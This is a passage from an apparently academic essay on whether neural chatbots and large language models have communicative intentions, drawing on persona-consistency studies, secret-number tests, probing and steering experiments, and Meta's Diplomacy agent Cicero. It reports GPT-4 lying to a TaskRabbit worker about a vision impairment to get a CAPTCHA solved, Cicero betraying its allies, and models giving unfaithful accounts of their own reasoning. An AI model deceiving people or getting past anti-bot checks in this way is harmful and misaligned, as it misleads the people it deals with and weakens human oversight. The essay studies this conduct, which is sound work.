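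The reply comes from Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*. They wanted chatbots to have something to say about real places, so they collected 1.1 million customer tips from the review site Foursquare. Their software looked up tips about the place named in a message and kept the ten worded most like the message. The network then composed a reply from the message and those tips.

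They printed the J.Crew reply as an example of an error, and traced it to an irrelevant tip. The exchange consists of one message and one reply, so there were no earlier turns to lose track of. The lookup brought in the wrong material and the network used it. This is a bit like a waiter reading out the wrong menu, except that a waiter who was trying to help a vegetarian find lunch would probably notice that his menu listed clothes. To that extent the example does support Cohen. (The second error they print is a reply that praises a restaurant's food and calls its service "lackluster", which plenty of human reviewers would be happy to sign.)

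### Networks that barely used the history

An experiment can show better than a transcript that early chatbots neglected the earlier conversation. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained several sequence-to-sequence networks on four collections of conversations. They then damaged the history in ten ways and measured how much worse the networks became at predicting the real next reply. If the damage made no difference, the network wasn't relying on whatever the damage had destroyed.

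In one example, a customer asks a shop assistant for a silk coat, and the assistant shows her some handmade ones. The network writes the customer's next line as "How much is it?" It gives the same reply when the words within each earlier line are shuffled into nonsense.

The figures follow the same pattern. Some of the networks were transformers, the design behind today's large language models. On a collection of everyday conversations, the transformer's perplexity was 28.73 with the history intact. Shuffling the words raised it by only 0.15, putting the earlier lines in a random order by 0.82, and removing the first line by 0.27. Removing the most recent line raised it by 2.43. Shuffling the words raised an older kind of network's perplexity by 3.37, but Sankar and colleagues conclude that both kinds left much of the information they had unused.

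The networks did use the history when a task couldn't be done without it. In one collection of dialogues, two people had to work out which friend they had in common. One network's perplexity on these dialogues rose from 10.6 to about 43 when it was given only the last line of the history. In small talk, by contrast, a sensible next line often depends on little more than the subject, so a network can predict fairly well while ignoring who said what. The transformers in this experiment had only two layers, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

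### Giving the network one person to be

Li and colleagues tried to fix the averaging by adding information about the speaker to the network's input. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusted to help predict that user's replies. Users who talked alike ended up with similar numbers. The network could therefore give a British answer to "Where do you live?" when replying as a user who sounded British, even if nobody in the data had asked that user the question.

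The gain in consistency was modest. Five judges compared pairs of answers from this network and from one without embeddings, and they rated the new network at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, excluding ties. One simulated user consistently said that he or she lived in London, England, studied business and was 18, even when the questions were reworded. Another claimed to live in Jakarta, answered "England, you?" when asked where he or she was from, and gave two different subjects of study.

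In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) gave chatbots personas in the form of short written profiles. They paid workers to write 1,155 profiles, with sentences such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing the person described in a profile, and produced nearly 11,000 conversations for training chatbots. A chatbot received a profile as part of its input and could use it when producing each reply.

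People rated the chatbots' consistency out of 5 after talking to them. A chatbot that wrote its own replies scored 2.98 without a profile and 3.14 with one. Another, which picked its replies from the training data, scored 3.36 without a profile and 3.44 with one. Both gains are small compared with the spread of the ratings. Chatbots trained on Twitter or film subtitles scored only around 2, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better training conversations. Profiles made a larger difference when people were shown two of them after the chat and asked which belonged to the chatbot. For the chatbot that wrote its own replies, they chose correctly 72% of the time if it had used its profile and 51% of the time, about chance, if it hadn't.

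The human workers scored 4.36 for consistency while pretending to be someone else, so people can describe themselves consistently without believing what they say. A worker who told her partner she had four children may have had none, but she was still taking part in a conversation.

A third repair is to check replies before they go out. Developers train a second network to recognise when two sentences contradict each other, and the software discards any candidate reply that conflicts with the profile or with an earlier answer. This check would catch "I'm a doctor" after "I'm a lawyer". But it compares only two sentences at a time, and some contradictions appear only when three are compared. If a chatbot says that it was born in 1990, that it was 22 when it graduated and that it graduated in 2008, any two of these claims could be true together, but all three can't.

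*PICon* (2026) questions chatbots with assigned personas in linked chains, as an interrogator would, and finds contradictions that no single pair of answers reveals. Its consistency score also counts how cooperative the answers are, since a chatbot could avoid contradicting itself by never answering properly. The three best groups of systems got their personas from text supplied while they ran, either in the prompt or through a lookup, and the two worst had learned theirs through extra training. So, at least for the systems tested, a persona seems to stay more consistent when the model can consult it as text at every turn than when it is trained in.

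Making language models larger has not solved the problem. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which large language models dropped an assigned persona while debating, collaborating or adapting to a user's preferences, and it proposes training models to be consistent by rewarding consistency over whole conversations. Both works predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they give no failure rates for them. The lawyer's mistake should be rare now, because the first answer is normally still in the context when the second question arrives. The recent failures occurred in harder tests, with chains of questions or pressure from a user.

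### Cohen and Galescu question ChatGPT

Cohen and Galescu's epilogue on ChatGPT contains a better test of consistency than either of the 2018 transcripts, because the model's input almost certainly included the earlier turns. They first asked ChatGPT to compare itself with plan-based dialogue systems. It described those as following "a predetermined plan or script". This is wrong about systems like Eva, which make and repair their plans as they go.

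When they corrected ChatGPT, it thanked them and agreed that plan-based systems don't follow a script, but in the next paragraph it wrote that such systems are "designed to follow a predetermined plan". After a second correction, it described the systems correctly. When they later asked who had told it about plan-based systems, it again referred to a "predetermined set of steps".

Cohen and Galescu also asked the chatbot whether it had intentions. It answered that it didn't have them the way humans do, but it mentioned its "primary goal" in the same reply, and elsewhere in the conversation it wrote "I was intending to provide a list". They conclude that an inconsistent system can't be said to understand, or even to be artificially intelligent.

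ChatGPT's statements about itself are weak evidence about whether it takes part in dialogue. A model learns from training how to talk about its own goals, and Cohen and Galescu themselves suspect that ChatGPT's developers shaped some of its answers. The repeated mistake is stronger evidence, because someone who accepts a correction with thanks and repeats the error a sentence later hasn't taken it in.

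But their general conclusion goes well beyond this. If a student agrees that whales are mammals and then lists them among the fish, her teacher will conclude that she hasn't understood about whales, not that she understands nothing. No person is consistent about everything, so inconsistency alone can't show a lack of understanding. The evidence also comes from a single conversation with the first public version of ChatGPT.

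### Does a chatbot think of a number?

In all these cases the earlier answer was in words, whether or not the chatbot used it. A harder test is to ask a chatbot to settle on something without revealing it. Bratman described how an intention also settles something, and an intention may go unspoken for a long time.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. On this account, the chatbot never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the set of possible ones.

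*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise and compares it with a party game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In Wheeler's "surprise version", the other guests secretly agree not to choose a word, and each answer only has to fit some word that is also consistent with the earlier answers. Everyone is deliberately playing the game, even though no one has chosen a word.

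A test that looks only for contradictions can't show whether the chatbot made a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a game in which the model picks a word from a fixed list and loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the others. Wheeler's guests, who chose no word in advance and only kept their answers consistent, could win this game every time.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test for the choice itself. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not to reveal it. After a standard acknowledgement ("I've thought of an integer"), they asked about one number, for instance "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They did this 200 times for each number, starting afresh each time. If the model has fixed a number $x$ and answers honestly, it says yes exactly when the question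 names $x$, so the probabilities of a yes must add up to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid \text{asked about } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(x=i)=1$$

For seven of the models the sum was zero, because they said no to every number. An individual "no" is a reasonable guess, since any given number is wrong nine times in ten, but a player who has chosen a number can't say no to all ten. When models said yes, it was mostly to 7, which people also tend to pick.

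A few models had sums close to one. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 reached 1.085, saying yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and to 6 in 20%. This doesn't show that the model had committed to a number. The text before the question was the same in every trial, and chance enters only when the software draws a word, so a number fixed before the question would have been the same in every trial and the model would always have said yes to it. The model seems instead to have decided how to answer after reading the question. With only three numbers to choose from, its sum rose to 2.18, and with thirty it fell to zero.

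Huang and colleagues also played a version of twenty questions in which the model compares its secret object with others ("Is it heavier than an elephant?") up to 250 times. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. They take this as a sign that the model had no object in mind. But when they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct order of sizes and weights, it still avoided contradiction in only 27.5% of games. Most of the failures in the original game could therefore be mistakes in comparing things, which a model might make whether or not it had a secret object.

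*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares a model told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options with a model also told which option it had chosen. Without a stated choice, the model's later answers were spread over all ten options. When the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. This shows that telling a model to choose isn't enough to make it form a choice, though the paper notes that it doesn't show that models cannot retain a hidden one. It is therefore a mistake to accuse the chatbot of lying about its number, because it hadn't chosen one.

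A model can keep a choice perfectly well once it is written down, and current models have somewhere to write. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model has to pick four numbers, put them through a long series of moves as in a card trick, and finish with two numbers that must match. Most models that answered directly almost never managed it, and the best succeeded 26% of the time. Among models that write out their reasoning first, o3-mini succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and DeepSeek-R1 in all of them. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, because the numbers are in the text rather than in a silent memory. (The model's earlier turns in this test are a fixed script, so it apparently picked its four numbers only when asked for the result.)

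*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) has the model host the game with a secret word, and argues that chatbots need a private working memory. Reasoning hidden from the user could serve as one. A person playing Hangman may write the word on a slip of paper and forget it until somebody guesses a letter, and we would still say she had chosen a word, as long as the slip is there later. If the software deletes the hidden reasoning after each reply, the word is lost, and the model has to start its next reply from the letters on the board.

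### Con men and recorded announcements

A contradiction alone doesn't show that there was no intention behind the words. Suppose a con man tells a widow that he is a lawyer, then forgets and tells her a week later that he is a doctor. He contradicts himself because he is trying hard to achieve something by what he says. Honest speakers also contradict themselves when they misremember, change their minds or aren't listening.

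Consistent answers don't show that a chatbot is taking part in a dialogue. A recorded announcement that the office is closed gives every caller the same message, and a chatbot whose prompt contains "I am a lawyer" will give the same profession however the question is worded. If the developer changes "lawyer" to "doctor", the chatbot will say it is a doctor just as consistently.

The lawyer transcript suggests that no single record of who was speaking controlled both answers. Unlike the con man, who has a real job, knows what it is, and could be caught out, the network had no profession for either answer to report truly or falsely. It also may not have had access to its previous answer. That is a reason not to treat its "I" statements as reports of a settled belief about itself.

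A failure bears on intention only if it involves an aim. Vinyals and Le's helpdesk network provides an example that Cohen didn't use. The network asked which operating system the user had, and the user answered "linux". A few lines later it asked whether the machine ran Windows, and then whether it was Windows XP or Windows 7. Someone who wanted to know the operating system could have asked any of these questions, but a persistent goal of finding it out would have ended with the user's answer.

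## Can training on text produce states that work like communicative intentions?

Vinyals and Le's helpdesk network kept producing questions about Windows after its user had answered "linux". The network was small and trained on a small set of chat logs, but some critics think a much larger one would also lack communicative intentions. They argue that people's intentions aren't in the text they write, so a network that learns only from text can't learn what people mean to achieve by writing it.

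Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave this argument its best-known form. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They call anything observable in language its form, whether it consists of ink, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains every pair of an expression and an intent it can evoke. For example, $M$ pairs "Open the window!" with a speaker's intent that a particular window be open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. The hearer starts from the conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and infers the rest from the situation and what she knows of the speaker. In an example borrowed from Clark, someone advises, "Never ask two China trips to the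 same party." The hearer has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

A network that learns to predict strings gets many expressions but none of the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it has.

### The octopus on the cable

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B.

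This works for a while. Most of the messages are small talk, which only has to be coherent, and Bender and Koller grant that O could keep it up. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks what he thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be pleased, but on Bender and Koller's account the reply has meaning only because she assumes it came from someone who meant something by it.

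Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O can't help her. (Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!")

The octopus has intentions of his own. He wants company and sets out to deceive A to get it, but he lacks the connection between her words and the things on her island. The story is therefore mainly about whether a predictor can learn what other speakers intend, and it assumes that the octopus already has aims. A chatbot could have the opposite problem, understanding very well what people use words to do but having no aims of its own in using them.

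Bender, Gebru and colleagues closed this gap a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They argued that it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do this. In a footnote, they added that steering a model towards a style or topic doesn't give it an intent, and proposed asking instead whether anyone is accountable for the truth of the output. Bender quotes the passage again in *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a blog post about misconceptions of her work. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) also takes as a premise that the models can't plausibly have the right intentions.

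Bender and Koller reject the objection that a very large amount of text might be enough, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and answer. This reply is weaker than the rest of their case, since a learner that has picked up general patterns doesn't need to memorise every pair. Their discussion of programming languages is more useful. They argue that a network trained on all the Java code on GitHub would have no way to learn what the programs do when they run. But some of that code consists of tests that specify which output a given input should produce, and they accept that a learner could get some of the meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

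People also write about communicative intentions in ordinary text, as in "I only said that to cheer her up" or "be blunt, I want to hear the flaws", and others respond to them. These exchanges carry information about which intents go with which words. Bender and Koller could answer that a sentence about an intent is still only form, and the dispute is partly about how much a learner can infer from form of this kind.

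A current chatbot would handle Bender and Koller's bear example far better than GPT-2 did, but this isn't a clean counterexample to their argument. They exempt training that supplies more than form, and post-training arguably does so through human preferences and checkable answers. Networks trained only to predict text provide a fairer test.

### What a predictor gains by guessing at aims

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, also starts from the fact that the network sees only text, but reaches a different conclusion. He opens with a model that continues the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that it was her favourite food and "she always made it for me when I was a child". The continuation is grammatical, but no author with one coherent set of beliefs would write it. Andreas thinks that to predict real text well, a network has to account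 for who wrote it.

He uses Bratman's scheme to describe where text comes from. A person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms a communicative intention $I$ that suits them, and produces an utterance $u$ that suits the intention. The training corpus records only the utterances, and their overall distribution is

$$p(u)=\sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\;p(I\mid B,D)\;p(u\mid I)$$

For a network partway through a text, the best prediction of the next word $w$ is therefore an average over the intentions the author might have:

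$$p(w\mid \text{text so far})=\sum_{I} p(I\mid \text{text so far})\;p(w\mid I,\ \text{text so far})$$

This has the same form as the sum over speakers that produced the lawyer who was also a doctor. That sum explained an inconsistency, whereas this one explains why a network should learn to be consistent within a text, because the first factor rewards it for working out what the author is trying to do. For example, a good continuation of "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else such an author probably believes, whether or not it is true.

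Andreas claims that language models are models of intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense". He argues that a model predicting text sometimes infers partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and that these representations affect what the model writes in the way that a person's intention affects what she writes. He adds that such models have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's motion planner does.

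Andreas's own demonstration uses a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote which. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That is about as accurate as possible if each token is a whole statement and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. One time in 16, an author who believes everything will happen to draw the first five statements from the same set, and will look just like an author who believes only that set. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the text it generated was the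 kind that author would write.

The experiments Andreas surveys use real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They never showed it the star ratings, but one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On film reviews, that unit predicted the simplified ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing it at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas counts this as a representation of a low-level communicative intention, to express an attitude to the product.

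In the second experiment, from 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas gave language models descriptions of simple laboratory work. They could tell from the models' internal states whether a beaker was full or empty, even where the text only implied it. When they edited the state to make a beaker "empty", the models never generated an instruction to pour it out.

These results are good evidence that the networks keep track of what lies behind the words. The network's representation of the beaker is at most a belief, and the review unit is more doubtful as evidence about intention. A network that predicted weather reports would probably have a unit for rain, which researchers could turn up to get forecasts of more rain, but rain isn't an intention. The review unit differs because somebody's attitude does shape a review, but nothing in the experiment shows that the network treats it as an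 attitude rather than as a property of the text.

As evidence that language models represent goals, Andreas cites a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. Describing the answerer as a careful Professor Smith who wants to be truthful raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. These results fit Andreas's account well, but the experimenters changed only the prompt and didn't examine the model's internal states. The description of the professor might therefore have affected the answers through the style of the text rather than through any representation of his goal.

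Andreas writes that the toy network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, since it doesn't even hold the same beliefs from one article to the next.

### Reading a state out, and changing it

Later researchers have studied the inner workings of much larger networks. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the output changes too. This matters here because an intention is supposed to bring something about, so a state that merely accompanies the output wouldn't be one.

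A probe can find information in a model's state that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows this with rhyming couplets. Given a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model has to end the second line with a rhyme. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so all three seemed to plan. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. These two models kept using the state at the last word of the first line, where a swap did change the rhyme.

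Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so even in Gemma the state could represent only the rhyme sound rather than a particular word.

An experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to showing that a model can plan a word. The model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity that the researchers had identified with "rabbit" was already present at the line break. When they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they injected the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model lost the rhyme but rewrote the whole line so that it led sensibly to "green".

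This looks like planning because of that lead-up. The 2025 paper *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines a model as planning only if the same internal state causes both the later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. In a simple case, a state for "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a", and removing the state changes the output. The paper reports that when writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

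A model's size seems to affect how it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measures how soon a model's line departs from the original when researchers steer it towards another rhyme. Steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling does in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning across language models and describes internal mechanisms that parallel those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

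### A model of the user

Unlike a rhyme, a communicative intention involves the reader, so it is more relevant whether a network represents the person it is answering.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they made and want either recognition or criticism. Each message ends with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before differs, either mentioning pride in the birdhouse or asking for bluntness about its flaws. Kwon trained a probe on seven phrasings of the two wishes and tested it on an eighth. Its accuracy reached 100% in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words was at chance.

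Most of this did not come from post-training. In the two models that Kwon also tested before post-training, the probe was 99% accurate. It was still 87% to 95% accurate when nobody stated the wish and the sender mentioned only that the thing was a birthday present for their mother, or that it was going in a portfolio, although a word-counting method was 65% accurate in these cases.

The models didn't always act on what they represented. When people wanted recognition, one small model gave unrequested feedback about a third of the time. Kwon then added a direction to its internal state, in effect pushing it towards "this person wants recognition", and the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 65% to 98%. Two other models showed the same gap between representation and behaviour and improved in the same way. The remaining three had mostly respected the wish from the start.

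However, the simplest way of deriving the push from the probe's best layer failed, so Kwon had to search for another direction and layer that worked. At full strength, the push can also override an explicit request for criticism. The state Kwon changed is therefore closely related to the one the probe read, but may not be the same.

Still, these findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind. Something in these networks distinguishes what the user wants. It was there before post-training in both models that Kwon checked, and changing something close to it changes the reply. Bender and Koller could appeal to their definition and argue that the state connects words about pride with words of praise but has no connection to an actual birdhouse. The dispute would then be about whether the words have meaning, rather than whether the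 network tracks what people use them to do.

### Whose aim is it?

Functionalism defines each kind of mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. On this view an intention can be made of anything, much as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. An intention fixes an outcome in advance and shapes what the agent does to reach it. In the experiments, the "rabbit" state fixes an ending and shapes the words that lead to it, and a different state leads through different words to a different ending. A functionalist can therefore argue that the network has an intention, though a small one.

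I think someone who accepts functionalism can accept that much and still deny that the intention is communicative, because it only concerns a word. A person filling in a crossword also picks words and works towards them without telling anybody anything. Kwon's state does concern another person, but it records what that person wants, and a receptionist can notice that a caller is upset without intending to do anything about it. A communicative intention would combine the two in a single state that represents some effect on the user and selects words to produce it. None of these interventions isolates such a state.

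The nearest thing to evidence is an anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites it and allows that there may be "a limited sense" in which models show something like communicative intentions. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and added that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

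Here the aim is to affect a particular hearer, and the reply serves that aim. But the evidence is a written monologue, and such monologues can mislead. *What's the plan?* cites studies in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote out reasoning that rationalised it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out its last digit along separate paths. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Claude gave that account after its answer, whereas GPT-4's monologue came before the reply and was part of the model's input, so it could at least have been a cause of the reply. A simple test would have been to edit the monologue and rerun the model.

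It also matters that a person gave GPT-4 its overall goal, but this seems a less serious objection, because people often carry out other people's goals. Most of Eva's aims also come from the user, and GPT-4, like Eva, had to add the intermediate ones.

Andreas's account raises a harder objection because, on his view, the network infers the intention of a probable author. A novelist who writes a blackmailer's letter has to represent what the blackmailer wants, which shapes the letter, but she isn't blackmailing anyone. If a chatbot's helpful reply comes from a representation of what a helpful assistant would be trying to do, perhaps only the imaginary assistant has the aim of helping.

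The comparison works for the novelist because she has her own intentions, such as finishing the chapter, and because nobody receives the letter. If she posted it to a neighbour, it would be hard to insist that the threat was only the character's. Real people do receive a chatbot's replies, as the TaskRabbit worker received a false excuse. The network may also have no aims beyond the character's, as the novelist does.

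Andreas had a good reason for refusing to call the toy network an agent, which was that its beliefs changed from one article to the next. The reason is weaker for a chatbot that post-training has fitted with one persona, at least as long as the persona holds. But he also points out that a language model doesn't begin with a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters the text little by little as the software draws each word. That agrees with the tests in which models told to think of a number hadn't chosen one. An aim could arise in the same way, by the luck of an early word, and guide everything after it. (Some people also find out what they want to say by starting to talk.)

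The distinction between the character's aim and the system's own is real for the encyclopedia network. It is weaker, though still present, for a chatbot with a steady persona that acts on people. Frankish (2023), in *What are Large Language Models Doing?*, finds it implausible to credit language models with communicative desires and also implausible not to, and the evidence leaves the question similarly unresolved.

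### Must the hearer recognise the aim?

For Grice, an aim directed at the hearer isn't enough. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise that aim and to respond partly because they recognise it. Suppose a chatbot has a state whose function is to cheer the user up. If the state works only by adding warm words that the user doesn't notice, it doesn't meet Grice's condition, just as Jones didn't when he left the handkerchief for the detective to find.

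Researchers could test for the missing part by looking for a state that represents whether the user has realised what a reply is for, changing it, and checking whether the next reply becomes more explicit about its purpose. None of the experiments above did this. The TaskRabbit lie comes closer than it might seem to, because a liar hides only the falsehood. She still wants her hearer to see that she is telling him something and to believe it for that reason. The excuse about poor eyesight would work this way, but that doesn't establish whether GPT-4 represented any of this.

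According to the philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah, the claim that language models lack communicative intentions depends on strong Gricean assumptions about what linguistic competence requires, and what we now know about human beings makes those assumptions untenable. If we drop them and fairly compare how people and models are built, Attah sees no good reason to think that the models lack such intentions.

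The part about people is plausible. Someone who shouts "Mind the step!" probably isn't thinking about whether her friend will recognise her intention, but she has certainly communicated. Others have found Grice too demanding for different reasons. Peet, in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, discusses the problem that speakers often don't much mind exactly how a hearer takes them. A host who remarks that the kitchen is a bit of a state may not mind whether her guest hears an apology or a warning, so she doesn't intend him to recover a single message. Armstrong proposes a model of communication between minds that does without Grice's intentions and is meant to cover many animals. *Language without communication intention* argues that a language could flourish among speakers who had no communicative intentions at all. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that theories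 like Grice's rely on assumptions specific to human beings and suit language models badly.

But even if Attah is right that there is no good reason to deny that models have communicative intentions, it doesn't follow that they have any. The case for them still has to come from evidence such as Kwon's. The standard can also be set too low. A definition loose enough to include "Mind the step!" still has to exclude a lift button that lights up when pressed.

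Cohen can agree with Attah about all of this, because he never mentions recognition in his argument. He requires a speaker to intend some effect and stay committed to it, which an agent could do without thinking about what the hearer recognises. But the evidence of commitment from inside the networks is limited. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Cohen's persistent goal has to continue after a reply fails, so evidence for it would have to come from what a chatbot does over several turns.

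## Do current chatbots pursue an aim in conversation and try again when they fail?

Cohen's complaint that neural chatbots neither aim at an effect nor look for another means when they fail is largely about what they do. Anyone can check it by watching a chatbot over several turns, without first settling what its internal states amount to. His criterion yields three tests:

- Effect: when someone changes the effect that the system is supposed to have on its hearer, and changes nothing else, its words change in a way that makes the new effect more likely.
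- Retry: when the hearer doesn't respond as hoped, the system tries something different that could still work.
- Stopping: the system stops once it has its result, however the result came about, and gives up once it learns that the result is out of reach.

An agent with a persistent goal would pass all three tests, but an alarm clock that gets louder until someone presses the button would roughly pass them too. Passing is therefore weak evidence of such a goal unless the system has many possible ways to act and its next attempt depends on why the last one failed.

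A large language model that has not been post-trained does not aim to affect a hearer. Its training never depended on what a reader did next, and if the software lets it keep generating text, it may write the other person's reply as well. It can, however, use another person's stated aim to predict that person's words. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well such models predict what people type to ChatGPT. Giving one model a short summary of what the person wanted cut its perplexity from about 98 to 48.

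### Rewarding the partner's reply

One early way to give a chatbot an effect to aim at was to reward it for what its partner said next. Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, had their chatbot answer a message $x$ with a reply $C(x)$. A second chatbot, playing the human, then answered with $I(C(x))$. The reward had two parts:

$$R=\lambda\,R_I\big(I(C(x))\big)+(1-\lambda)\,R_C\big(C(x)\big)$$

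$R_I$ scored the partner's answer, for instance by its length, its emotion or its number of food words. $R_C$ was the probability an ordinary language model assigned to the chatbot's own reply, which discouraged nonsense.

One of the partners was a public version of Vinyals and Le's network, the one that had called itself a lawyer and a doctor. This partner's answers grew from an average of 3.7 words to 10.1. The trained chatbot seems to have drawn out longer answers partly by writing strange things, since the perplexity of its replies, given the messages they answered, rose from 50 to 111. Training it to get the same partner to use food words didn't work at all.

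This chatbot passes a narrow version of the effect test. But its reward covered only a single exchange, so training did not reward a second attempt.

### Cicero's planned moves

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in ordinary English.

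Before each message, a planning program predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It picks a move for Cicero and, for the player who will receive the message, the plausible move that would help Cicero most. A language model then writes the message with both moves in its input. Bakhtin and colleagues call these moves "intents".

Cicero's developers also ran a rough test of whether its plans affect what it says. In one Diplomacy position, with Cicero playing England, they gave its language model different plans without changing the board. When the plan was to take Belgium with French help, the model produced a message asking France for support, and when the plan was to let France have Belgium, it produced one offering support instead.

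Diplomacy experts then rated messages written in 126 situations. The model's messages were consistent with the plan 93% of the time when its input included the planned moves, 83% when the moves were left out, and 76% when the board was left out too. A message that fits the plan is therefore not enough to show that the model used the plan.

Cicero's software also estimated how the other players would move after receiving each draft message, and discarded drafts that made Cicero's own planned move worth less.

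On the retry test, the planner recomputed the intents after every message sent or received. In a practice game against one of the researchers, Cicero asked for Tunis and met a refusal. It pointed to Serbia and Rome as alternatives for the other player, who called them impossible targets. Cicero then spelled out the moves that would get there, and the other player gave way. (Bakhtin and colleagues printed this as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts worked.)

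Cicero had little of the commitment that Bratman and Cohen require, however. Its final move $a$ was the one that maximised

$$u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a),\qquad \lambda=0.003$$

where $u(a)$ is the move's expected value and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would make it after such a conversation. What Cicero had said thus counted for something, but the small $\lambda$ left it free to do otherwise when another move was better. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which Cicero betrayed its allies once the alliances no longer helped it to win. Cohen's theory permits an agent to drop a goal that has lost its reason, so this isn't a failure of persistence. But winning was the only aim that Cicero kept throughout a game, and everything below it was open to revision after each message.

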